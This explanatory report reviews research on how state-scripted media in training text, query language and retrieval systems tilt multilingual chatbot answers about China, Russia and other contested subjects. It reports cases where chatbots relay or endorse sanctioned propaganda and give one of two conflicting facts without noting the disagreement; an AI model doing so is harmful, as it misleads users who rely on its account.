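The first study compared 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping, with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, another public collection drawn from Common Crawl. The comparison looked for shared sequences of five words. About 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, overlapped with the articles so heavily that one text was probably copied from the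 other or both from a third. This count would include pages that reprinted a scripted article to criticize it.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest were elsewhere on the web, so a developer who blocked a list of state outlets would miss them. The matches were also concentrated in politics. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while documents about soccer or the weather matched at close to the overall rate of 1.64%. The overall rate therefore understates how much state-written text a model processes on subjects where the state has a position to defend.

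The article counts about 41 times as many documents containing state-written text as documents from Chinese Wikipedia's site. This comparison is somewhat uneven because it includes copies of state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on its own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the state-written text was still 12 times as common.

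The developers of commercial models may have filtered the state-written documents out of their training text, which they do not disclose. The second study tested this indirectly. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of these documents, gave several GPT and Claude models the first half of each, and checked whether the models completed it almost word for word. They did so for 3% to nearly 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A model is unlikely to produce ten specific words in order unless it processed them in training, so the commercial models had probably trained on this material, though how much of it is unknown.

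### Adding state news to a model

Finding a text in the training data doesn't show that it changes any answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues changed the training data of Llama 2 13b, which anyone can download and which had trained on very little Chinese. They continued its training on three alternative sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, similar in topic, date and length
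- general web text from CulturaX, similar in length, without the documents that matched state-written text

Each version then received the same English-language training in following instructions and answered 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer of a Llama 2 model without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text made no difference, the new version would give the more favorable answer about half the time.

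After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Training on unscripted state news or general web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, and so did the version trained on general web text. The version trained on unscripted state news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

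Because the second set covered similar topics and dates, the government's scripting itself seems to matter, beyond the choice of subjects. Waight and colleagues suggest that models learn material more easily when its phrasing is consistent. This would give a coordinated campaign an advantage over an equal number of independent writers, who each phrase things differently.

The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over to commercial models. The last documents a model trains on tend to influence it most, and in this experiment the state news came after nearly everything else. Every added document in the first set was also state-scripted, compared with about one in sixty matching documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, and in which direction. The article's supplement includes a full repetition on the newer Llama 3.1.

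### The same questions in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers about China should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one in Chinese and one in English. The answers were translated into a common language so the assistants did not know which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time on other questions, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

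These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favorable, not how much more favorable it was. The figure could reach 100% even if the only difference were one extra compliment in each Chinese answer.

In a larger test with a language model as the judge, the pattern was stronger in the more capable model of each family. It was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, with a similar gap between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet. If the cause were poor comprehension of Chinese, the pattern should have been weaker in the more capable models. Several models' answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear trend for Britain or the United States.

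Researchers' questions may differ from those of ordinary users, so the fifth study repeated the comparison with 822 real questions from a public record of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The result was the same. In a sample of users' political requests in Chinese, about half asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. The account in those answers may therefore reach readers who don't know that a chatbot wrote it.

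### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live. In such a country, government control of the press can affect most of the text in that language. Spanish and Arabic don't qualify, because their speakers are spread across many countries. The models answered about 134 questions on each country's leaders and institutions, once in English and once in the local language. The less press freedom a country had, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two were about equally favorable, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical.

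Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and some of their languages have little digital text. If a model wrote more blandly in those languages, its answers would look more favorable to any government. To test this, Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the same languages. They found no relationship between press freedom and how favorable the answers were, so blandness is an unlikely explanation.

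The models in the article were out of date by the time it appeared, but the researchers write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that their findings hold for newer ones. Their companion page, *Cross-National Audit*, covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Its comparison leaves out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the results for DeepSeek may exclude many of the most sensitive subjects.

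The six studies give different kinds of evidence. Only the Llama study changed a model's training text, so only it tests experimentally whether state news makes answers more favorable. The tests of commercial models are also experiments, but they vary the query language, so they show that the language changes the answer but not why. The first two studies describe what the training collections contain and what the models probably trained on. The relationship with press freedom is a correlation. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that state media's influence on training text explains all six better than any alternative. They write in Good Authority that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence the models.

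### Why one model can give several accounts

A model uses the same parameters for every language, but what it learned in Chinese doesn't show up equally in English. This is partly because words in different languages usually consist of different tokens. B-language reports about the invented strike link "market" to the B-language tokens for the town, but a question in English starts from other tokens. The model can use those reports to answer it only if both sets of tokens lead to the same internal representation of the town. Research that Waight and colleagues cite has also found that some groups of parameters matter mainly for particular families of languages.

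The Llama experiment fits this explanation. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also affected the model's answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. Answers in English changed too, so some influence crosses over even between languages with almost no common vocabulary. Shared tokens don't guarantee a shared account, though. Chupilkin found a large gap between Russian and Ukrainian, which have similar alphabets and many similar words.

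Other experiments have tested how much knowledge a model shares across languages. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) examined *unlearning*, which means adjusting a model so that it no longer produces a particular fact. Unlearning a fact in one language often partly removed it in others, which would not happen if the model stored each language's facts separately.

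Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested the opposite process, in which a fact learned in one language becomes available in another. They trained a small model on English, then on Persian text from which they had deleted every sentence mentioning the subject of any of 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The model then had to pick the right answer from five similar options. If it did better than chance in Persian, that knowledge would have to come from English.

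| Training on Persian text | Correct in Persian, among facts the model got right in English |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All sentences about the subjects deleted | 39.9% |
| Full text | 59.7% |

Some knowledge did cross over, but the result is closer to that of a model with no Persian training than to one with the full text. Deleting a similar number of unrelated sentences made almost no difference, so the loss comes from the missing facts, not the smaller amount of text.

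Facts the model got right in English were much more likely to transfer to Persian when the English text mentioned their subjects often. Globally known subjects appeared a median of 196,000 times, and 41.5% of the facts about them transferred. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world appeared a median of 284 times, and 25.0% of the facts about them transferred, which is no better than without any Persian training. The second percentage represents only six of 24 facts, because the model got just 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts right in English.

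The experiment used a far smaller model than any commercial chatbot, and two languages with different scripts. Larger models still show some separation between languages. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested models on questions about particular regions, in English and in the region's own language. Four frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher in the regional language, while 18 of 20 models with downloadable parameters scored higher in English. The frontier models evidently have regional knowledge that they don't always use when questioned in English.

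If accounts of contested events behave like these facts, an account that is widespread in English can carry over to other languages, while one that English texts rarely mention will mostly stay in its original language. The residents' explanation of the invented strike, which appears in two C-language documents, would then be very unlikely to appear in an English answer. It could carry over even less easily than an ordinary fact, because English texts already contain a competing account of the strike.

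### Ordinary opinion and a favorable tone

Ordinary opinion, as well as state control, could make a model's answers about China more favorable. Chinese speakers may write more favorably about China than English speakers do, even without instruction from the government. The Llama experiment offers some support for this, since even general Chinese web text made the model's answers more favorable. Scripted news had a larger effect, so ordinary opinion doesn't explain the whole result. In commercial models, nobody outside the companies can separate the effect of ordinary opinion from that of state control.

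Censorship also makes it harder to know what ordinary people think. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the development of a multilingual model, describes filtering Russian-language training text on certain topics. It argues that this text is one-sided because laws suppress the alternatives, not because society agrees. This is a reasonable argument about the text as a whole, but a filter can't separate pages whose writers were repeating an official position from pages whose writers sincerely held it. Developers who filter text this way are also deciding whose account a model learns.

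Alternatively, models may write more positively in some languages, whatever the subject. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) provides a way to check this. Lim and Röttger asked four models to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the United States, using matching prompts in both languages. Another model labeled each text as favorable, neutral or unfavorable towards the issue. The table subtracts the percentage of unfavorable texts from the percentage of favorable ones, so a positive number means favorable texts were more common.

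| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

The two American models were more favorable to both countries in Chinese, so a generally positive tone may explain a little of their shift on China. But GPT-4o-mini became 35.6 points more favorable to China and only 7.4 points more favorable to the United States. The two Chinese models became more favorable to China and less favorable to the United States, which a positive tone can't explain.

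### The developer's country and choices after pretraining

Lim and Röttger also measured how far the mix of favorable, neutral and unfavorable texts changed with the query language and with the country where a model was developed, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.0663 for the language and 0.0559 for the country. The language mattered more on many issues concerning China, while the country mattered more on most issues concerning the United States. In Kim and Kim's small study of territorial disputes, the model's origin mattered more, so which factor has the larger effect seems to depend on the subject. Lim and Röttger treat their findings about origin as descriptive because they tested only two models from each country, and the models also differ in training text and much else.

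One of those differences is post-training, which comes after pretraining on large amounts of text. In this second stage, developers use example answers and ratings to turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chatbot. Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* that a model's preference for particular countries originates in post-training. They compared the base and chatbot versions of seven small models from the United States, France and China. Each model read short invented incidents between two real countries, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers also swapped the two countries' roles to check whether a model consistently favored one of them.

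Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. The clearest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had no significant preference as a base model but favored China by odds of about 18 to 1 as a chatbot. It was the only chatbot that clearly favored China. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from their developers' countries. If the direction were random, a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight.

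A base model that appears neutral on this test may still have a preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might reveal an existing preference instead of creating one, because base models are not tuned to answer multiple-choice questions. The incidents are also invented, so a model can make little use of what it learned about real ones. Post-training could set a general leaning towards a country, while pretraining could supply the specific account of what happened in Crimea or Tibet. The Llama experiment supports a role for pretraining text, since all its versions received the same post-training but still gave different answers.

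Post-training could also create differences between languages if developers did most of it in English and it affected English answers more than answers in other languages. Little is known about how the leading companies divide this work among languages. If uneven post-training were the whole explanation, it should affect the languages of countries with and without a free press equally, but the 37-country comparison found a difference between them.

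Bladon and Bent's figures suggest that the query language has an effect before post-training. All seven base models already shifted towards China when the incidents were in Chinese instead of English, although the shift was small, raising the odds in China's favor by about 38% on average. Bladon and Bent conclude that post-training did not significantly increase this shift. Pretraining text is the obvious possible cause, but the translation could also be responsible. Claude translated the incidents into Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency, and that style alone might lead a model to continue as Xinhua would.

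## Which languages' sources a search brings back

When a model searches for documents, its answer can include an account that hardly appears in its training text, provided the search finds it. Search could therefore offset some of the imbalance that comes from training, depending on which documents it returns. The research systems described below choose from many millions of passages and typically give the model only five.

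### From a question to five passages

The work starts before anyone asks a question. The system's operator cuts every document into passages of about 100 words and runs each passage through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a vector (a long list of numbers). Training teaches the network to give similar vectors to a question and to the passages that answer it. When a user types a question, the same network turns it into a vector q. The system then compares q with the vector d of each passage, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

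similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The passages with the highest similarity become candidates. A second network, the reranker, processes the question together with each candidate and scores the passage's relevance. This takes much more computation per passage, so the reranker works only on the candidates. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, describe a standard version for Wikipedia in 13 languages, in which the embedding model selects 50 candidates and the reranker passes the best five to the language model. The reranker cannot recover a relevant passage that is not among those 50.

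The similarity formula has no term for language. Language affects the results partly through the collection, which may contain 35 passages in English for each one in a smaller language, and partly through the embedding model and the reranker. "The strike hit a market" would ideally have the same vector in English and in language B, but vectors also carry traces of the language itself, so a question in B can end up closer to a B-language passage than to an equally relevant English one. Embedding models and rerankers are also trained on far more text in some languages than in others, and they assess relevance less reliably in languages with less training text.

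### A score for language preference

If a search returns mostly English passages, it may be favoring English, or the best passages may simply be in English. Park and Lee (2025), in *Investigating Language Preference of Multilingual RAG Systems*, tried to separate the two by changing a passage's language while keeping its content. (RAG is short for retrieval-augmented generation.) They ran a search, recorded the rank of each passage, translated the passages that were not in the query language, and ranked them again. The score for one question is

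score = 100 × (places gained) / (places that could have been gained)

A passage in 11th place can gain at most ten places, and a passage that falls counts as gaining none. Suppose someone asks in English about the invented strike, and the search ranks a B-language passage 11th and a C-language passage 6th. After both are translated into English, the B-language passage rises to 3rd and the C-language passage stays 6th. Together they have gained eight of a possible fifteen places (ten for the first and five for the second), so the score is 53.

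Park and Lee measured how far passages rise in search results when they are translated into different languages, with a higher score meaning a larger rise. They used 2,827 questions that people had asked Google in English, translated into eight languages. For questions in English, passages in English scored about 57, and passages in the seven other languages scored between 34 and 38. For questions in French, passages in English scored about 48 and passages in French 44. Park and Lee conclude that search favors documents in high-resource languages and in the language of the question, and that the resources of the document's language matter more than those of the question's language.

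Translation quality could produce some of this pattern, because software translates better into English than into Korean. Park and Lee therefore repeated the test on 100 questions with a stronger translator, GPT-4o-mini, and describe the results as consistent with the earlier ones. Most are, but for questions in Korean, English passages had scored slightly higher than Korean ones in the earlier test and scored lower with the better translations (42.6 against 47.2).

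### Adjusting for where the answers are

A year later, Park and a partly different team argued that the apparent preference for English mostly reflects where the evidence is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion*, took the scores from the earlier method and used a regression to predict them from six variables for each pair of query language and document language:

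- the document language's share of the 50 passages that the search returned
- the number of passages in that language in the whole collection
- the typical length of those passages
- the share of questions whose answer page exists in that language
- the share of questions about a place where people speak it
- whether the question and the document are in the same language

If s is the score for one pair, φ the list of its variables (in logarithms, except for the last, plus a constant) and β the weights on them, the regression chooses the weights that minimize

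Σ (s − φ · β)² + λ |β|²

The second term makes this a ridge regression, which keeps the weights small when several variables overlap. The adjusted preference is the part of s that the variables don't predict, s − φ · β, plus the average raw score to keep it on the same scale as the raw scores.

| Query language | Raw score, own language | Raw score, English | Adjusted, own language | Adjusted, English |
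|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 45.8 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 38.7 |
| Japanese | 45.5 | 45.4 | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| Portuguese | 39.8 | 47.2 | 46.1 | 40.6 |
| Korean | 42.2 | 44.4 | 43.4 | 37.7 |
| French | 43.7 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 |
| Italian | 41.7 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Spanish | 41.3 | 47.4 | 38.2 | 40.7 |

Park and colleagues conclude that the preference for English largely disappears and that a preference for the question's own language takes its place, but their table only partly supports this. English led in five of the seven languages before the adjustment and still leads in three after it, by smaller margins. For questions in Spanish, passages in Chinese have a higher adjusted score (40.4) than passages in Spanish. Park and colleagues attribute the remaining strength of English and Chinese to the embedding model's training text, which was 43.9% English and 20.5% Chinese.

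Park and colleagues' main evidence about where the answers are found is that English Wikipedia contained the answer page in 73.29% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 1.4% for each of six other languages. Each case is one of 2,827 questions asked in one of 13 languages, for a total of 36,751. But the benchmark's list of answer pages came from English Wikipedia, and Park and colleagues found the counterparts in other languages by following links between editions. A Korean article that answers the question but has no such link counts as missing. They acknowledge that the low percentages do not mean the questions are unanswerable in other languages, and in their check, adding search raised one model's score on Korean questions by almost 15 points.

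The 73.29% figure therefore describes a benchmark that started from English speakers' questions and English pages. Such a figure would be hard to define for a contested event, because asking which Wikipedia has the answer page assumes that everyone agrees on the answer.

### Does the adjustment remove too much?

The first variable in the regression, a language's share of the returned passages, is a problem because the search itself produces that share. If an embedding model favors English passages in its ranking, English takes a larger share of the top 50, and adjusting for that share removes part of the preference the regression was meant to measure. It is like testing whether an employer favors men after adjusting for the share of men on the employer's own shortlist.

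This could matter a great deal, because for one of the three models the raw score has a correlation of 0.994 with a language's share of the returned passages. That is strange for a score from a test designed to change only a passage's language, and it suggests that the raw score measures little more than which languages the search returned. After the adjustment the correlation is 0.142, which Park and colleagues present as validation. But a regression is designed to remove the correlation with any variable included in it, so the correlation would fall like this whether or not the variable belonged there.

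They also ran a more independent test, moving the answers step by step from all Korean to all English. A measure that doesn't depend on the location of the evidence should hardly change. The raw score varied by 10.35 points and the adjusted score by 9.56, only 7.6% less.

The remaining preference for the question's own language is also uncertain. The last variable marks pairs in which the question and the document share a language, and an ordinary regression with that variable would leave those pairs with no average advantage. In the published scores they average 44.6, while the mean of all raw scores is 38.3. If Park and colleagues applied their formula as written, the advantage remains because the ridge penalty kept that variable's weight small, and the size of the advantage depends on how strong a penalty they chose.

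### What the search returned

Two appendices in the same article provide simpler evidence. One lists the languages of the 50 passages returned for each query language, and the other gives the collection's passage counts, from which one can calculate each language's share.

| Language | Share of the collection | Share of top 50, question in this language | Share of top 50, question in English | English share of top 50, question in this language |
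|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1.2% | 17.4% | 1.6% | 23.1% |
| Arabic | 2.5% | 15.3% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 23.8% | 4.9% | 27.0% |
| Thai | 2.8% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 32.4% |
| English | 19.0% | 44.1% | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The questions, the collection and the embedding model stayed the same, so these differences come from the language of the question, including any flaws in its translation. Asking in Korean instead of English makes Korean passages about eleven times as common among the results, which supports a same-language preference without the need for a regression. The Korean result may not generalize, though. When the question is in Thai, Thai passages are still rare, and English passages make up almost a third of the results.

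English makes up a larger share of the results than of the collection in every row. For the non-English questions, the excess is moderate and may be justified, because English speakers asked these questions and English Wikipedia answers them well. The table can't show how much of the excess comes from a preference for English.

An engineer needs to know the cause, because a biased embedding model and a lopsided collection need different fixes, but the cause makes little difference to the answer a reader gets. Someone who asks in English about a war receives an account written from passages that are about 1% Arabic, whether the model ranked the Arabic passages too low or the English ones were better. Choosing English passages because they are better is easier to defend for a question about a film, where a passage in any language would give the same answer, than for a question on which passages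 in different languages give different accounts.

The invented strike shows how much a collection can do by itself. Imagine a search that is completely indifferent to language and finds all hundred documents equally relevant, so that it in effect draws ten at random. Ninety documents remain undrawn. The chance that the first C-language document is among them is 90/100, and the chance that the second one is too is then 89/99:

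(90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 0.81

| Source language | Documents | Chance that ten documents include none | Chance that five documents include none |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | below 0.01% | 0.2% |
| A | 20 | 9.5% | 32% |
| B | 8 | 42% | 65% |
| C | 2 | 81% | 90% |

If documents were drawn at random, with no bias in ranking, the residents' explanation would be missing about four times in five. The attacked side's version would be missing 42% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the attacker's, only because the attacker published more. Cutting the list from ten documents to five makes both gaps worse. Real searches don't draw at random, and a question asked in C would probably return both C-language documents.

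### From fifty passages to five

Reranking narrows the mix of languages further. When Wang and colleagues used a common reranker on questions in 13 languages, English and the query language together supplied most of the final five passages. They report more than 70% in their introduction and about 60% in their analysis. Park and colleagues used the same embedding model, the same 13 languages and a very similar set of questions, and in their data the two languages' combined share of the 50 candidates averages about 45%. So even on the lower figure, English and the query language make up a larger share of the final five than of the candidates.

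Wang and colleagues argue that this makes answers less accurate. They divided the 50 candidates by language, had a model answer separately from each language's best passages, and kept whichever answer scored highest. The average score for Llama 3.1 rose from 48.9 to 63.6, on a scale where 100 means the answers contain every three-character sequence in the correct ones. They conclude that the candidates already contained better evidence in other languages and that the reranker had ranked it too low. One of their examples is a question about who plays the blue lady in the film *The Fifth Element*. The top five passages were in the query language and didn't give the answer, while a passage in another language that did give it ranked tenth.

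The example is convincing, but the 14.7-point gain exaggerates how much language bias lowers the score. Keeping the best of several answers requires knowing the right one, and it raises the score even when language is irrelevant. If two sets of passages each independently lead to a correct answer half the time, at least one will do so 75% of the time. The method also makes useful evidence look more widely spread across languages than it may be. When several languages lead to equally good answers, each gets an equal share of the credit, so an easy question counts as evidence for all of them.

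This objection applies less to a separate result, that the correlation between the rerankers' relevance scores and the quality of the resulting answers was below 0.2 for every combination of reranker and model. Rerankers' scores are therefore poor predictors of which passages will help, and this may favor passages in familiar languages. Wang and colleagues also retrained a reranker to reduce the bias.

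### Agents that choose their own search languages

Current chatbots often search more than once. A search agent is a model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to continue, so it can search in languages other than that of the question. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this well, using 200 tasks that each call for at least two languages. In one task, the agent has to identify a town from a church and a person. The task's database has a usable name for the church in French but not in Serbian, and for the person in Serbian but not in French. It names neither in English or Chinese.

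Ten recent models attempted each task in English, in Chinese and in a third language connected with one of the clues, using Google search. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, averaging 69.7% correct answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, averaging 33.8%. Zeng and colleagues then classified each failed search by the first stage that went wrong.

| Where the failed search fell short | Share of classifiable failures |
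|---|---|
| Stayed in the language of the question or in English | 5.8% |
| Switched, but to a language that did not help | 22.2% |
| Reached some of the required languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Reached all the languages but missed some of the evidence | 32.3% |
| Found the page with the answer but still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

The first three rows add up to 65.7% (after rounding), so most failed searches had not covered the required languages. Very few had stayed in one language throughout, but the agents often chose the wrong language or stopped too early. The third prompt language made wrong turns about twice as common and incomplete coverage much rarer, but did not improve the score much. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, but it stayed in the question's language or English in 15.5% of its failures, more than any other model.

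Incomplete language coverage did not necessarily cause the two-thirds of failures where it occurred, because it was at least as common among searches that succeeded. Zeng and colleagues found that 20.5% of successful searches had reached all the required languages but missed some evidence, and their other figures imply that about 7% had reached all the languages and found the answer page. The remaining 72% or so produced the right answer without covering all the required languages. The agents may have found another route to the answer or already known it. Partial coverage does seem to help, because a median of 25.0% of queries were in required languages in successful searches, compared with 13.7% in failed ones.

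A contested event is a harder test in one respect, because it gives an agent less reason to keep looking. An agent working on one of these tasks can tell that it hasn't yet found the town. An agent that asks in English what happened in the invented strike immediately finds an account that looks complete and includes a United Nations count. Nothing in that account indicates that two documents in C explain the disagreement over the target.

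### Search engines' AI summaries

Commercial search companies don't disclose how they rank passages for their AI summaries, but outsiders can count the sources displayed. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 500 everyday English queries that people had typed into Bing, such as how long to steam artichokes, and translated them into Chinese. In June and July 2026 they submitted both versions to Google and to Baidu, China's best-known search engine. Google produced a summary for about 97% of queries in each language. Baidu did so for 82% in Chinese and only 4% in English, too few for a comparison of its English sources.

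| Compared summaries | Sites in common | Sites in total | Overlap | Median similarity of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google in Chinese and Google in English | 179 | 5,341 | 0.034 | 0.791 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in Chinese | 103 | 3,183 | 0.032 | 0.813 |
| Baidu in Chinese and Google in English | 25 | 3,095 | 0.008 | 0.701 |

The overlap is the number of sites that appear in both sets of summaries divided by the number that appear in at least one. Changing the language on Google altered the set of sites about as much as changing the search engine did, but the answers stayed fairly similar. This is harmless for a question about cooking artichokes, since Chinese and English cooking sites presumably agree.

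The method makes the overlaps look somewhat smaller than they are. It counts the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia as different sites, and gives a site that appears once the same weight as one that appears hundreds of times. Baidu's summaries drew on only 443 sites, so their overlap with Google's English summaries could not have exceeded 0.17, even if all 443 had appeared in both. The researchers also searched from Milan, and Baidu may behave differently there than in China.

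The similarity figures compare the embeddings of two answers, and embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. So "the strike hit a depot and killed 12 fighters" and "the strike hit a market and killed 40 civilians" could well score as similar. An audit of contested events would have to compare what the answers claim.

Baidu's Chinese summaries also relied heavily on a few sites. The most common one supplied 27.1% of all references, compared with 6.6% for Google in Chinese. Several of the leading sites were Baidu's own, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer service. A Baidu summary, which lists 15 sources on average, can therefore depend largely on Baidu's own platforms.

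### Sanctioned Russian outlets

The audits of Russian state media check how often chatbots use its outlets. The European Union blocked RT and Sputnik after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but chatbots can still find and relay their articles. In 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked chatbots questions in five languages, and nearly 18% of 300 responses cited sources attributed to the Russian state. That category includes official government channels as well as the sanctioned outlets, and some of the questions were deliberately biased.

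The wording of a question can lead a search to such sources. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos, in which researchers took 50 claims from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but it was founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, and is under EU and US sanctions. The researchers turned the claims into questions and put them to five models in English, German and French. In 52% of responses, the model rejected or debunked the claim in some way. In 16.6% it treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate or endorsed it, and in 30.9% it discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions.

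These percentages apply to questions built from the foundation's own claims. One fabricated claim was that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products. Few reliable sites have probably written about something so bizarre, so even an unbiased search would rank the original page highly for a question that repeats its wording. The C-language documents about the invented strike, by contrast, compete with 98 others on the same subject. The model versions also matter. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the study used a retired model that had never been part of the public ChatGPT.

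A test of products that people use was more reassuring. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions that reporters and NewsGuard wrote, based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but some of the AI summaries above search results gave more reason for caution. If that difference holds generally, it matters because far more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news.

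None of these three studies isolates the effect of the query language. Policy Genome's counts come closer, because Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for some Russian answers but for none of the matching English ones. This is what one would expect from a search that favors the question's language, since Russian outlets publish mostly in Russian.

Users can also ask for sanctioned Russian outlets by name. In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from such outlets, according to The Insider, an independent Russian news site. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok supplied summaries, links and excerpts, and did not consistently mention the sanctions. Gemini and Mistral's Vibe complied only after repeated requests, and Meta AI refused. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports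 that some chatbots supplied the content even after opening pages that said the outlets were under sanctions.

Reporters Without Borders sees Meta AI's refusal as proof that chatbots can comply with the sanctions. The refusal also makes it harder to learn how the Russian state describes the war, since state media are the most direct source for that. A label naming the owner and the sanctions would let readers judge the source, but it would not satisfy a law meant to keep the material from circulating.

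## What models do when sources in different languages disagree

After a search returns documents, the model has to write one answer from them, even if they disagree. To test whether language affects this step, researchers usually skip the search and give the model the documents directly. Many also fill the documents with invented facts, because a model that has learned an account of a real event might repeat that account regardless of the documents.

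### Two statements that trade languages

Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory sentences in a collection of real news articles. For example, one sentence said John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of a band called Cinderfax, and another, in a different article, said it was John Ashwren. They had made up the band and both singers. They then asked a model who the vocalist was.

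Suppose the Delcroft article is in English, the Ashwren article is in Chinese, and the model answers "Delcroft". The model may have chosen that name because the article was in English, because the article came earlier, or because the name looks more like a singer's. Östling and Kurfalı therefore ran each test again with the two articles' languages swapped. They kept the names, the order of the articles and the languages of the other articles the same.

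| Delcroft in English, Ashwren in Chinese | Delcroft in Chinese, Ashwren in English | What the model followed |
|---|---|---|
| Delcroft | Ashwren | English |
| Ashwren | Delcroft | Chinese |
| Delcroft | Delcroft | Something other than language |
| Ashwren | Ashwren | Something other than language |

The study tested 12 models on contradictory sentences in two different languages, using every pairing of English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and asked each question in all five languages. The text collections ranged from about 1,000 to about 25,000 words, and each model answered 2,400 of these questions at each length.

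GPT-5.2, the most advanced model in the study, never named both people in the 2,400 short cases and did so in 13 of the long ones. In almost all the other cases, it gave one name without mentioning that another article disagreed. No other model named both people in more than 23 cases at either of these lengths.

The question ended with an instruction to answer with only the full name, which left models little room to report a disagreement. Östling and Kurfalı repeated some of the tests without that instruction. The totals in the next table are larger because they include 600 cases in which both sentences were in the same language.

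| Model and length | Named both, with the instruction | Named both, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, short | 2 of 3,000 | 1,113 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5-nano, short | 1 of 3,000 | 367 of 3,000 |
| GPT-5-nano, long | 0 of 3,000 | 12 of 3,000 |

The instruction therefore explains a good part of the first result. But even without it, GPT-5.2 gave a single name in 63% of cases, although the collection was only about two pages long. GPT-5-nano almost stopped reporting disagreements when the collection was long.

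The models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have helped. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier research in which leading models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them. But people who ask a chatbot about a war rarely tell it to do that. They are more likely to ask something like "How many people died in the strike?", which presupposes one answer, as the question about the vocalist does.

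### Which language the model follows

Östling and Kurfalı conclude that factors other than language decided at least 90% of cases, but this figure uses the wrong denominator. They compare the count for a single pair of languages with 1,200, the number of swapped tests for all ten pairs, when each pair has only 120. In the pair with the highest count, English and Russian with GPT-5-mini, the answer followed one of the languages in 97 of 120 tests.

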